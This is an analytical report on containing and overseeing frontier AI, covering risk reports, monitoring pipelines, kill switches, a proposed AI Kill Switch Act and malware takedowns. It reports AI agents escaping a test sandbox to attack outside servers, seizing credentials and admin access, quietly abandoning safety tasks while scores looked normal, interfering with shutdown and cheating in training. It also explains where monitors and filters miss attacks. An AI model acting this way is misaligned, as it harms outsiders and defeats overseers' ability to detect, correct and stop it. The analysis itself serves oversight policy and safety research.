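Engineers usually answer this with several layers of protection. If two barriers each fail once in a hundred attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together only once in ten thousand. But the failures may not be independent, because a model good enough to defeat one barrier is more likely to defeat the other, and both may rely on the same password or software. If whatever defeats one barrier always defeats the other, the two together still fail once in a hundred attempts, as often as one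 alone.

OpenAI now designs its research systems on the assumption that agents may take over any single machine or service. It also recommends using AI agents to attack the defences continuously, because gaps often appear when several harmless-looking changes combine over days or weeks. This is sensible, but the next model may be able to find flaws that these agents missed.

Having fewer openings is more reliable. Disconnecting the machines would have protected outsiders from both companies' agents but limited what the tests could measure. OpenAI allowed its software service because some tasks needed it. A judge could reasonably require full isolation for the most capable models and accept that some tests would be less realistic.

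### What mathematics rules out

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that perfect containment is impossible in principle. They proved that the problem of predicting harm is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running that program would harm people.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. Given any program, someone could write a new one that first runs the original harmlessly and then, if the original finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when the original finishes, so a perfect harm checker could determine whether any program finishes. Turing proved this impossible, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

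This rules out a general test that always gives the right answer. However, the proof doesn't depend on how intelligent a program is, so it also applies to software for lifts and aircraft, and engineers still prove useful things about those. They only need an answer about one particular program, and they can choose a design simple enough to analyse. They can also use a checker that rejects any program it can't verify as harmless. It will reject some harmless programs, but it need never approve a harmful one.

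For example, suppose the water company's agent can affect the outside world only by sending one of three commands (open, close or hold) to a small controller. The controller refuses to open a valve when the water level is too high. Engineers can check every combination of command and water level without understanding the agent. The same approach has worked on real software. Computer-checked proofs show that seL4, a small program that forms the core of an operating system, keeps other programs separate as its specification requires.

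These proofs cover only what their authors wrote down. The seL4 proofs hold only if the hardware works correctly, and a proof about the valve controller would not reveal that a contractor had connected the bench to the live network by another route. A person also has to decide which water levels count as dangerous.

Alfonseca's argument is more worrying for a general agent that writes and runs its own programs on machines with many connections. Engineers can still restrict what such an agent can affect, but the restrictions that make a proof possible may also make the agent much less useful. Whoever judges containment should therefore ask for proof that a few critical barriers will hold, where that is realistic, rather than proof that a frontier model will always behave well.

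### Why a favourable verdict expires

Anthropic's August risk report gives an unusually detailed public argument about these questions, and METR's October review shows how much such an argument can depend on a model's limited capabilities. In that review, Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk mainly to those limits rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

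The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same.

A judge who considered a system contained because its model was too weak to escape would have to reassess each stronger model, even if its behaviour and the barriers stayed the same. A verdict based on barriers that don't depend on the model's skill, such as physical disconnection, could hold for several generations of models.

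This verdict was soon out of date. The risk report covered models that existed on 15 July, and METR published its review on 20 October. Between those dates, Anthropic finished training at least one newer internal model, and it finished another in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which deals with AI speeding up AI research, METR again judged the risk low but now thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

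METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. If a dangerous model were a year away at the old pace, it would arrive in a little over six months at the new pace, or in about four at the top of the range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't fully check the reasoning behind its conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

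A judge can allow for this by stating which future models an approval covers. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low and that this finding also applied to later models within a specified scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed that argument. A limit based on capability is better than a fixed expiry date, because the increase in capability can vary widely from one model to the next. But somebody has to test each new model against that limit before the developer gives it the old model's permissions.

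## How much does monitoring catch, and is it soon enough?

Monitoring catches many of the harmful things AI agents do, but often only afterwards. Published detection rates range from almost zero to 100%, depending on the test, and most come from Anthropic. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that only Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have published anything about how they check the agents they use internally.

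### Four links in a chain

For monitoring to work, a company has to record what an agent does, a program has to flag anything suspicious, a person has to review the flags, and someone has to act on the findings. A harmful act gets through if any step fails. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would work only about two times in three. The delays at each step also add up.

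Companies don't check everything they record. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, describes one monitor that checks a quarter of the exchanges in which the company's most common agents take actions, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Even if each exchange has only a 0.2% chance of selection, the monitor has an 86% chance of seeing at least one exchange in a run of 1,000, although that one may look harmless.

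Sometimes there is no record. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company didn't log set an agent to work on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its helper agents deleted many jobs. The company found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no log to confirm this.

Few flags reach a person. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported about 10,000 flags a week from its coding agents. After automatic filtering, a researcher read summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By April, researchers were reading about 50 a week. The filters then discarded 95% of one monitor's flags, and in a small test they kept four of five planted attacks. The monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many jobs, but neither got through the filters to a researcher.

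Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments, which stayed in use too long as a result. OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face but let the tests continue. OpenAI's responders must now pause an agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. This is a good rule because it requires responders to pause the agent when they are unsure.

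### Agents work faster than reviewers

Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a researcher who read transcripts once a week could easily not have reached a run's transcript until days after the agent had finished. Even a half-hour delay can be too long, since fifteen outside systems ran Mythos 5's malicious package in about an hour.

The actual delays were much longer. The Office of Rep. Casar pointed out that the earliest of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident took until August to find. In another case, a group of Claude agents quietly stopped doing part of a safety research task while their automated scores still looked normal. No one read the agents' shared notes for three days, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's August report.

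Blocking an action before it takes effect removes the delay. Anthropic found in tests that its new real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents. Its new after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried the company most, but they caught the others. OpenAI told Axios that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but both companies already knew what had happened when they ran the checks, so the results are weaker evidence about the next incident. Real-time blocking also makes false alarms more disruptive, since each one interrupts legitimate work.

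### What the published tests found

Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring never caught half of the attacks and caught only 8 every time. It caught the other 12 in some trials but not others. Axios also reports that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour, which matches the share of attacks it caught at least once. If every attack went through all ten trials, the rate for a single trial must have been lower, between 23% and 47%.

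Axios introduces these figures while discussing Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, but the monitoring appendix of that report doesn't include the 40 attacks. They aren't among the monitoring results in the April update either. Axios doesn't explain what the attacks involved, so it is hard to say how closely they resembled anything an agent would really do. The tests that do appear in the two Anthropic documents mostly had better results:

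| Anthropic's test | Caught |
|---|---|
| February: 187 artificial transcripts of subtle attacks | 91% |
| February: 37 simple attacks supplied by Britain's AI Security Institute | 100% |
| February: real transcripts edited to contain an attack | 5 of 5 |
| April: artificial reasoning by a model playing a misaligned character | 72% |
| April: artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
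| April: real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour | 5 of 7 |
| April: attack strategies devised by a METR tester | 7.5 of 10 |
| April: the same tester's best strategy | about 0% |

The results seem to depend heavily on who designed the attack. The monitors did very well against most of the artificial transcripts, but worse against a skilled person who spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. Anthropic thinks its models would be unlikely to find and exploit the worst weaknesses without being told about them. That may be true of current models, but it is another safety argument that depends on the models' capabilities being limited.

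Nearly all of these figures measure only whether the monitor raised a flag. GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge the whole system from them, because later filters may discard a correct flag. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which reveals little if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish what share of output they monitor, what share of simulated attacks reaches a human reviewer, what share of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. If the simulated attacks are realistic, multiplying the three shares would give a rough estimate of how often an attack gets as far as a decision on whether to act.

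According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the second stage of filtering in Anthropic's August report cuts false alarms about 185-fold but loses most of the true hits in two cases.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day and ten of those sessions are harmful. The company's monitor catches half of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand. Each day the monitor produces five true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so reviewers read about 200 flagged sessions for every harmful one they find.

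If a fraction *b* of sessions is harmful, and the monitor flags a fraction *h* of the harmful sessions and *f* of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are correct is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Here that is about 0.5%. Even if the monitor caught every harmful session, reviewers would have to check about 100 flagged sessions for each harmful one they found. Cutting false alarms tenfold instead would help more, reducing that to 21.

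Companies add filters to reduce the number of false alarms that reviewers must check. Suppose a filter removed false alarms as effectively as the one thezvi describes but also discarded half of the true alarms. Reviewers would then need only about three reviews to find each harmful session, but the system would catch a quarter of the harmful sessions instead of half.

The reviewers in the example have a fairly easy job. In April, Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the internal traffic they checked, ten times the rate in the example. When the company searched 481 million old transcripts for signs of internet access, the first scan picked out 9.2 million, and only seven runs were part of serious incidents. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so Claude read them, and the result depends on how much Claude missed.

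### Misses that time can and cannot fix

If a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each harmful act, an agent that tries ten times will escape notice only about one time in a thousand. Anthropic used similar reasoning in April when it argued that a model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once, and so would probably leave evidence. The company made an exception for attacks that change the model's weights or instructions to discourage further attempts. Later detection also helps little if the first attack does irreversible damage.

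Watching for longer doesn't help if a monitor consistently fails to recognise a certain kind of act. The results from the 40 simulated attacks suggest that this is a real problem, since 20 of them escaped detection in all ten trials. If each attack had faced an independent 50% chance of detection in every trial, the odds would have been about 25 to 1 against even one escaping all ten. Some of the 20 may have had a small chance of detection, since an attack that the monitor catches one time in ten will still escape ten trials about 35% of the time, but bad luck is unlikely to explain most of them.

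When a monitor consistently misses violations, the system can look safer over time because months pass without an alarm. To find the misses, the company needs evidence from outside that monitor. Staff can read a random sample of unflagged sessions, or compare an agent's logs with separate network records. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* also recommends regularly planting known violations to check that the alarm still works. These tests would reveal that a monitor had stopped running, but not a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

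### What monitoring is good for

An imperfect monitor can still prevent a lot of harm, because people who expect a company to check its logs are less likely to misuse its systems. It is harder to say whether monitoring deters models. A misaligned model that expected to be caught might do nothing, or it might wait until it could act unnoticed.

There is better evidence that monitoring finds faults early. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed signs that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat in training, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. Anthropic later found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and reported these cases before they led to anything worse. The company also acknowledged in July that watching the logs of its hacking tests in real time would have helped it find the internet connection sooner.

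Transcripts are useful even when nobody reads them in time to stop misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors, but the company had kept the transcripts and could search them afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Companies need to keep transcripts for longer than faults in their monitoring usually go unnoticed, which at Anthropic has been most of a year.

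### Could an outside agency see the warning signs?

The Institute for Security and Technology based its warning levels on a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts decide in advance which signs to look for and then record when they appear. The institute lists seven signs of a possible loss of control. The last column below is a judgement about what an agency could see from outside the company.

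| Sign | What might reveal it | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | Missing or inconsistent reasoning records | Rarely |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users | Partly, through complaints |
| Deception | Different behaviour in tests and in use | Partly, if the model is public |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown or hiding errors | Rarely |
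| Unauthorised acquisition of resources | Odd network connections or permission requests | Only where the agent intrudes |
| Pursuit of a wrongly learned goal | Failures in unfamiliar situations | Often, if the model is public |
| Gradual drift in behaviour | Unlogged changes or less truthful answers | Partly, by repeating tests |

The institute's scale runs from level 1, where these signs appear only in research settings, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. At level 3, the same pattern appears across several deployments. Level 4 includes cases that combine three or more signs or cause measurable harm. One of the institute's researchers says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that people can still correct the problem at level 3 but may be losing that ability at level 4.

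Real incidents don't always fit a single level. The attack on Hugging Face could count as level 1 because it began in a controlled test, or as level 4 because it did measurable harm. An agency that wanted to base emergency powers on these levels would need to decide beforehand how to classify such cases.

Outsiders can see some of the signs. Victims sometimes notice an intrusion, as Hugging Face did, and testers with access to a model can learn more. According to ai.rud.is, Britain's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models in late July, and in ten runs the model acted against real targets on the internet.

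But OpenAI's incident mainly involved an internal research model that outsiders could not have tested, and the early warnings were in the company's own records. When Representative Casar asked Anthropic for the logs of its incidents, the company did not release them. Without a right to see such records, an agency would depend on companies to disclose early warnings. If they didn't, it might learn of a problem only from the damage, at about the point where the institute expects loss of control to begin.

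## What can a kill switch stop?

A kill switch works only on machines that its operator controls, and only once a person or a program triggers it. It can't undo what the model has already done.

### How a company shuts down a hosted model

A powerful hosted model runs on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it. Each group of machines holds a copy of the weights, and other software passes customers' requests to them. The operator stops inference by ending the programs that run the model or by no longer sending them requests. The weights stay in storage, so the operator can study the model and restart it later.

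The operator can also cut off particular users by closing their accounts or cancelling the digital keys their software uses. Salesforce sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that blocks the credentials an agent needs, so a customer can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account. Cutting off users works well against a criminal customer, but not against an agent that the operator itself is running.

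Limiting computing power slows a model down and gives staff more time to understand what it is doing. A limit might also have changed what OpenAI's agents did in July, because the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from agents using an enormous amount of reasoning. But a slow agent can still do serious harm with one command.

An older system can keep a service going while the newer model is off, but only if someone has kept the older system ready and checked that it can do the job. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) advises businesses to find out in advance which tasks could move to another provider, an earlier model or a process without AI. An earlier model may have the same fault as the newer one if the developer trained them in similar ways.

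OpenAI used several of these measures after the July incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. In mid-August, many jobs were still waiting, and its largest planned training run of that kind was on hold.

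OpenAI wants to eventually have severe alarms trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. That makes sense for a laboratory test, where a false alarm wastes some research time. The choice would be much harder for a model that helps run a hospital.

### When the switch works

A kill switch can stop a system completely only if the operator controls every copy and knows where each one is. This can be difficult even inside one company. OpenAI began containing its agents on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down. On 29 July they found another version still running, according to OpenAI's technical report.

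Someone also has to notice the problem and be willing to act. OpenAI's on-call staff had that chance on 27 June and let the tests continue.

A kill switch must be out of the system's reach. On 19 July the agents obtained credentials for services that manage passwords and access permissions at OpenAI. Operators rely on services like these to shut a system down, so an agent resisting shutdown might have tried to use them to prevent it. A safer switch would use separate accounts and machines that no agent can access.

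Finally, the operator has to be able to cope with the disruption of a shutdown. A bank with no fallback for its fraud checks will want to be very sure before it switches them off, and the delay could do more harm than an unnecessary shutdown.

Shutting a system down completely does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By then, agents from a different internal model had already used keys left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Stopping Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious package from outside systems. A model also keeps what it has learned. Clearing the servers did not remove the agents' habit of using a message board, and the agents that rebuilt the board on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first one was in use.

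A developer who publishes a model's weights can't shut down the copies other people download. Those copies run without contacting the developer, who has no account to close and usually doesn't know who has them. Taking down the original page stops some new downloads, but anyone who already has the weights can post them again. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities of its July agents.

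In 2024 CNAS suggested building the switch into hardware, using chips that run only with a valid licence. Authorities could then cut off the computing power behind a model even if its weights were public. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need much better protection against tampering. Countries with access to such chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of the most advanced ones.

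### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American law requires developers of powerful models to keep a working off switch, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Representative Ted Lieu's office. On 23 July, Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expects very few companies to reach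 the revenue threshold. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the coverage could change considerably.

Under the bill, companies would need to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. The bill only tells DHS to *consider* requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or falling back to an earlier version. The press release, however, describes the ability to slow a system as a requirement. Lieu defends the bill partly by arguing that in June officials had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. If DHS left the gentler measures out of its rules, officials might face much the same choice again.

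DHS could issue an emergency order after any of four kinds of "covered incident":

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or shuts it down.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

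The definition of a loss-of-control scenario sets no minimum harm. Read literally, it could include a shopping agent that buys things nobody wants because it has learned to seek discounts. The main protection against misuse is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order through the Director of CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it had obeyed. DHS would then check compliance, for instance by inspecting the site, and report to Congress.

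A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A mistaken order could keep a model offline for a week before DHS had to respond. That is a serious drawback, but an emergency order would be useless if it lapsed whenever a company objected. The right to go to court is a clear improvement on the June order, which gave Anthropic no comparable route.

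Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would total $500 million, the lowest yearly revenue at which the bill covers a company. But a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during an emergency might avoid any fine by repairing it a few weeks later. The bill doesn't explicitly require companies to rehearse a shutdown, which is the most obvious way to find such a defect before an emergency.

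The bill's effect on open weights is unclear. A company can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so applying the requirement to open models would probably effectively ban covered companies from publishing them. The bill only directs DHS to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, doubts that the government could use a kill switch law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) also reports his worry about a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum.

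He is probably right about speed. A company would have up to 15 days to report an incident, while the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days. DHS could order a shutdown only after determining that an incident had occurred. But a company with a working switch can use it without waiting for DHS, so the requirement to keep one could still prevent harm. His worry about a false baseline is also reasonable, because companies could meet the standard on paper with a switch they had never tested.

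### Would the July incident have counted?

Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both the attack on Hugging Face and the problems behind the June order. It isn't clear that the bill would have covered either.

| Requirement in the bill | OpenAI's July incident | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Development used over $100 million of computing power | The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably |
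| The company offers the system to others | The main model was internal, but Sol was a commercial product | Doubtful for the main model |
| The company earned $500 million from the system in the previous year | OpenAI earned far more from its products as a whole, but nothing from these two models in 2025 | Depends on the reading |
| The system pursued an unintended goal | Agents left the sandbox and attacked outsiders | Yes |
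| This happened outside structured testing | The attack began during a test of hacking skill | Probably not |

The biggest obstacle is the bill's exclusion of anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and TechRepublic concludes that the July attack may not have qualified for a shutdown order. DHS could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which did not include Hugging Face's servers. But "other structured testing" has no such definition, so OpenAI could argue that its agents were still working on their test tasks.

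The bill also seems to exclude models that a company never offers to outsiders. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads it this way. The text could also be read to include them, because a company that qualifies through its public products must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and an expensive internal model might be one. But if each model has to qualify separately, even a newly released model could be exempt until it had earned $500 million in a calendar year.

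Excluding testing makes sense because testers need to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a company might test less if every bad result could lead to a federal shutdown. But the exclusion should end when a system affects anyone outside the test. Congress could add that limit to the bill in one sentence, and make clear that the bill covers internal models.

The dates help explain the mismatch. The posted draft is from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Lieu and Moran cited the attack when they announced the bill, but they had not drafted it with that attack in mind.

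The jailbreak behind the June order is no better a fit. Amazon's researchers had shown that someone could misuse Fable 5, which is different from an incident in which the model pursued its own unintended goal. Their work would probably also count as structured testing.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, or sponsors will have to reintroduce it. His chances may be better next year, because House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him to chair their caucus. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists a kill switch among several ideas in Congress and reports no consensus on which could become law.

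### Who switches off a military system?

The bill would require companies to keep a kill switch, but NSPM-11, the June memorandum on national security AI, is meant to restrict its use on AI systems that troops depend on. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

The White House applies the need for approval in those last words to disabling and degrading a system as well as modifying it, and CFR reads the rule the same way. On that reading, a company may have a switch as long as it can't use it alone. The words could also apply only to modifying a system. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, leaves them out when it quotes the rule, which makes the rule look like a complete ban.

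This is hard if the company hosts the model. A contract can forbid the company from turning off its own servers, but the company would still be able to do it. An agency that wants to remove that ability has to run the model on its own machines or build a system that needs two approvals.

Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, such as for testing, and must report each exception to two White House advisers. An agency could presumably use an exception to let a developer keep its own kill switch during a test.

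The AI Kill Switch Act has no exemption for military systems, so a company that serves the Pentagon might have to comply with both the Act and the memorandum. A DHS shutdown order would create little legal conflict, because the order would itself be a form of federal approval and a statute would override the memorandum in any case. But the Secretary of Homeland Security wouldn't have to consult the Secretary of Defense, and could switch off a model during an operation without knowing who was relying on it.

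The problem is harder when a company wants to act alone. Suppose its engineers notice at two in the morning that a model has begun hiding its actions, and the Pentagon uses the same model to plan supply flights. The Act would require the company to be able to stop the model, but under the memorandum the company would need approval before stopping the Pentagon's service. The switch might be useless if the company had to wait until morning for an official to approve its use.

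The simplest solution is for the company to control the commercial service and for the Pentagon to run its own copy and hold the switch for it. Congress would need to say that a company isn't responsible for stopping copies it doesn't operate. The company should still have to warn the Pentagon about faults it finds, because it will usually understand the model better and see problems across many more users.

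If the Pentagon keeps using the company's servers, the contract could ensure that a named duty officer is available at all hours to approve a shutdown. It could also list emergencies in which the company may pause the model first and explain afterwards. Either way, the crew should have a fallback they have practised using. The sailors on watch at the naval base should be able to disconnect the network-defence agent themselves, since they would be the first to notice if it started attacking the wrong server.

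### Would a machine want people to use the switch?

Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. A switch is more dependable if the system has no reason to resist it, and researchers have studied when that would be true.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that is designed to do what is best for a person without knowing for certain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

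Suppose the water company's agent can close a valve. It estimates a 60% chance that this would be worth +10 to the company and a 40% chance of −10. Closing the valve at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0.

If the agent asks an engineer who always judges correctly, she allows the good closure and stops the bad one, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent does better by letting her control the switch, because her decision gives it information about what the company wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for such an agent than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

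A real engineer makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer at rate *e*, she allows the good closure with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*. Asking her is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. If she is wrong more than 40% of the time, this falls below 2, and the agent would do better to act alone.

That may sound like an easy standard to meet, but it gets much stricter as the agent grows more confident:

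| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect judge | Error rate above which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the agent benefits from asking only if the judge's error rate is lower than its estimate of its own chance of being wrong. An agent that is 99% sure it is right will ignore a judge who errs 2% of the time. That is fine if its confidence is justified, but an overconfident agent will ignore people who could have corrected it. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a machine may also lose its reason to obey a shutdown command if programmers make a mistake in how it represents people's possible goals.

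Delay also matters. If waiting for the engineer reduces the value of asking by 1, to 5 − 10*e*, asking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 30% instead of 40%. For an agent defending a network against an attack that takes seconds, the harm from even a short wait could outweigh the benefit of a person's judgment.

The original game assumes the person knows whether the action would be good. Andrew Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that a machine may then avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, the water company's agent might see a pressure reading that the engineer can't. If it predicts that she would stop a useful closure because she lacks the reading, it may do better by acting without asking. Showing her the reading could solve the problem, but only if she can trust what the agent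 shows her.

The result depends on a machine that values learning what people want. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Sven Neth argues that some machines might not value this. Others might value learning what people want but doubt that the person's answer would reveal it.

The most serious objection is that, in the game, the robot's goal is already to do what is best for the person. A machine with a different goal gains nothing from the person's judgment and may lose a great deal by being switched off. Developers don't yet know how to train a frontier model that reliably has the robot's goal, so the game describes a possible aim for them and is not evidence about current models.

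The game also has only one machine and one person, but the attack on Hugging Face involved multiple agents. One OpenAI agent planned to run unauthorised code on the platform's servers, then recognised that this might be wrong and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

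## Can a system that has spread to other machines be removed?

Police and security researchers have disabled ordinary malicious software on thousands of other people's computers, usually by exploiting the software's design. There is no public case of anyone doing this to a capable AI agent that was trying to survive. Such an agent would probably be harder to trick, but it would need much more powerful computers, which are easier for investigators to find.

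### Kill code against ordinary malware

In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that encrypts files and demands a ransom, hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted many British hospitals. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a nonsense web address that nobody owned, and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address for about $11 to track the outbreak and found that doing so had largely ended it. But computers that WannaCry had already encrypted stayed locked, and altered versions appeared within days.

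Emotet was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals control. Its operators sold access to other criminals, who often installed ransomware. Infected computers contacted the botnet's servers about every fifteen minutes, which gave police a way to reach them. On 26 January 2021 Germany and seven partner countries took over the botnet, and police replaced an Emotet update with a file of their own. The FBI agent Newman (2021) explained to an American court, in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, that the file changed the malware's encryption keys and its list of servers, so the computers reported to the police instead of the criminals.

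Police also sent out an uninstaller, which ran at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each computer's own clock. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* cites an analysis showing that the uninstaller deleted the entries that started Emotet but failed to move the program file. The German prosecutor Bertram (2022), in *Gefangen im Netz*, describes the leftover file as quarantined. The uninstaller did not remove any ransomware or other malware that had arrived through Emotet.

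Police redirected more than 50,000 computers, a small share of the roughly 1.6 million infected machines reported in the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. However, the larger figure covers nearly ten months, and many owners may already have cleaned their computers. In the United States, about 2,000 of the more than 45,000 computers that investigators had identified had received the police file by 19 February. A computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to get the file.

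Emotet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed new versions of it on computers that TrickBot already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), of the security company Check Point, report that TrickBot itself lost 94% of its core servers in a takedown in October 2020 but still had more than 140,000 victims over the next 11 months.

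PlugX, which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to steal files, was an easier target because its makers had built in a command that made it delete itself. Each copy contacted a server at one fixed address. A French security company found the server in September 2023, and French police controlled it by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. The FBI tested the command to check that it did not affect other files, then worked with the French police to send it to infected American computers. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, the Justice Department announced that month.

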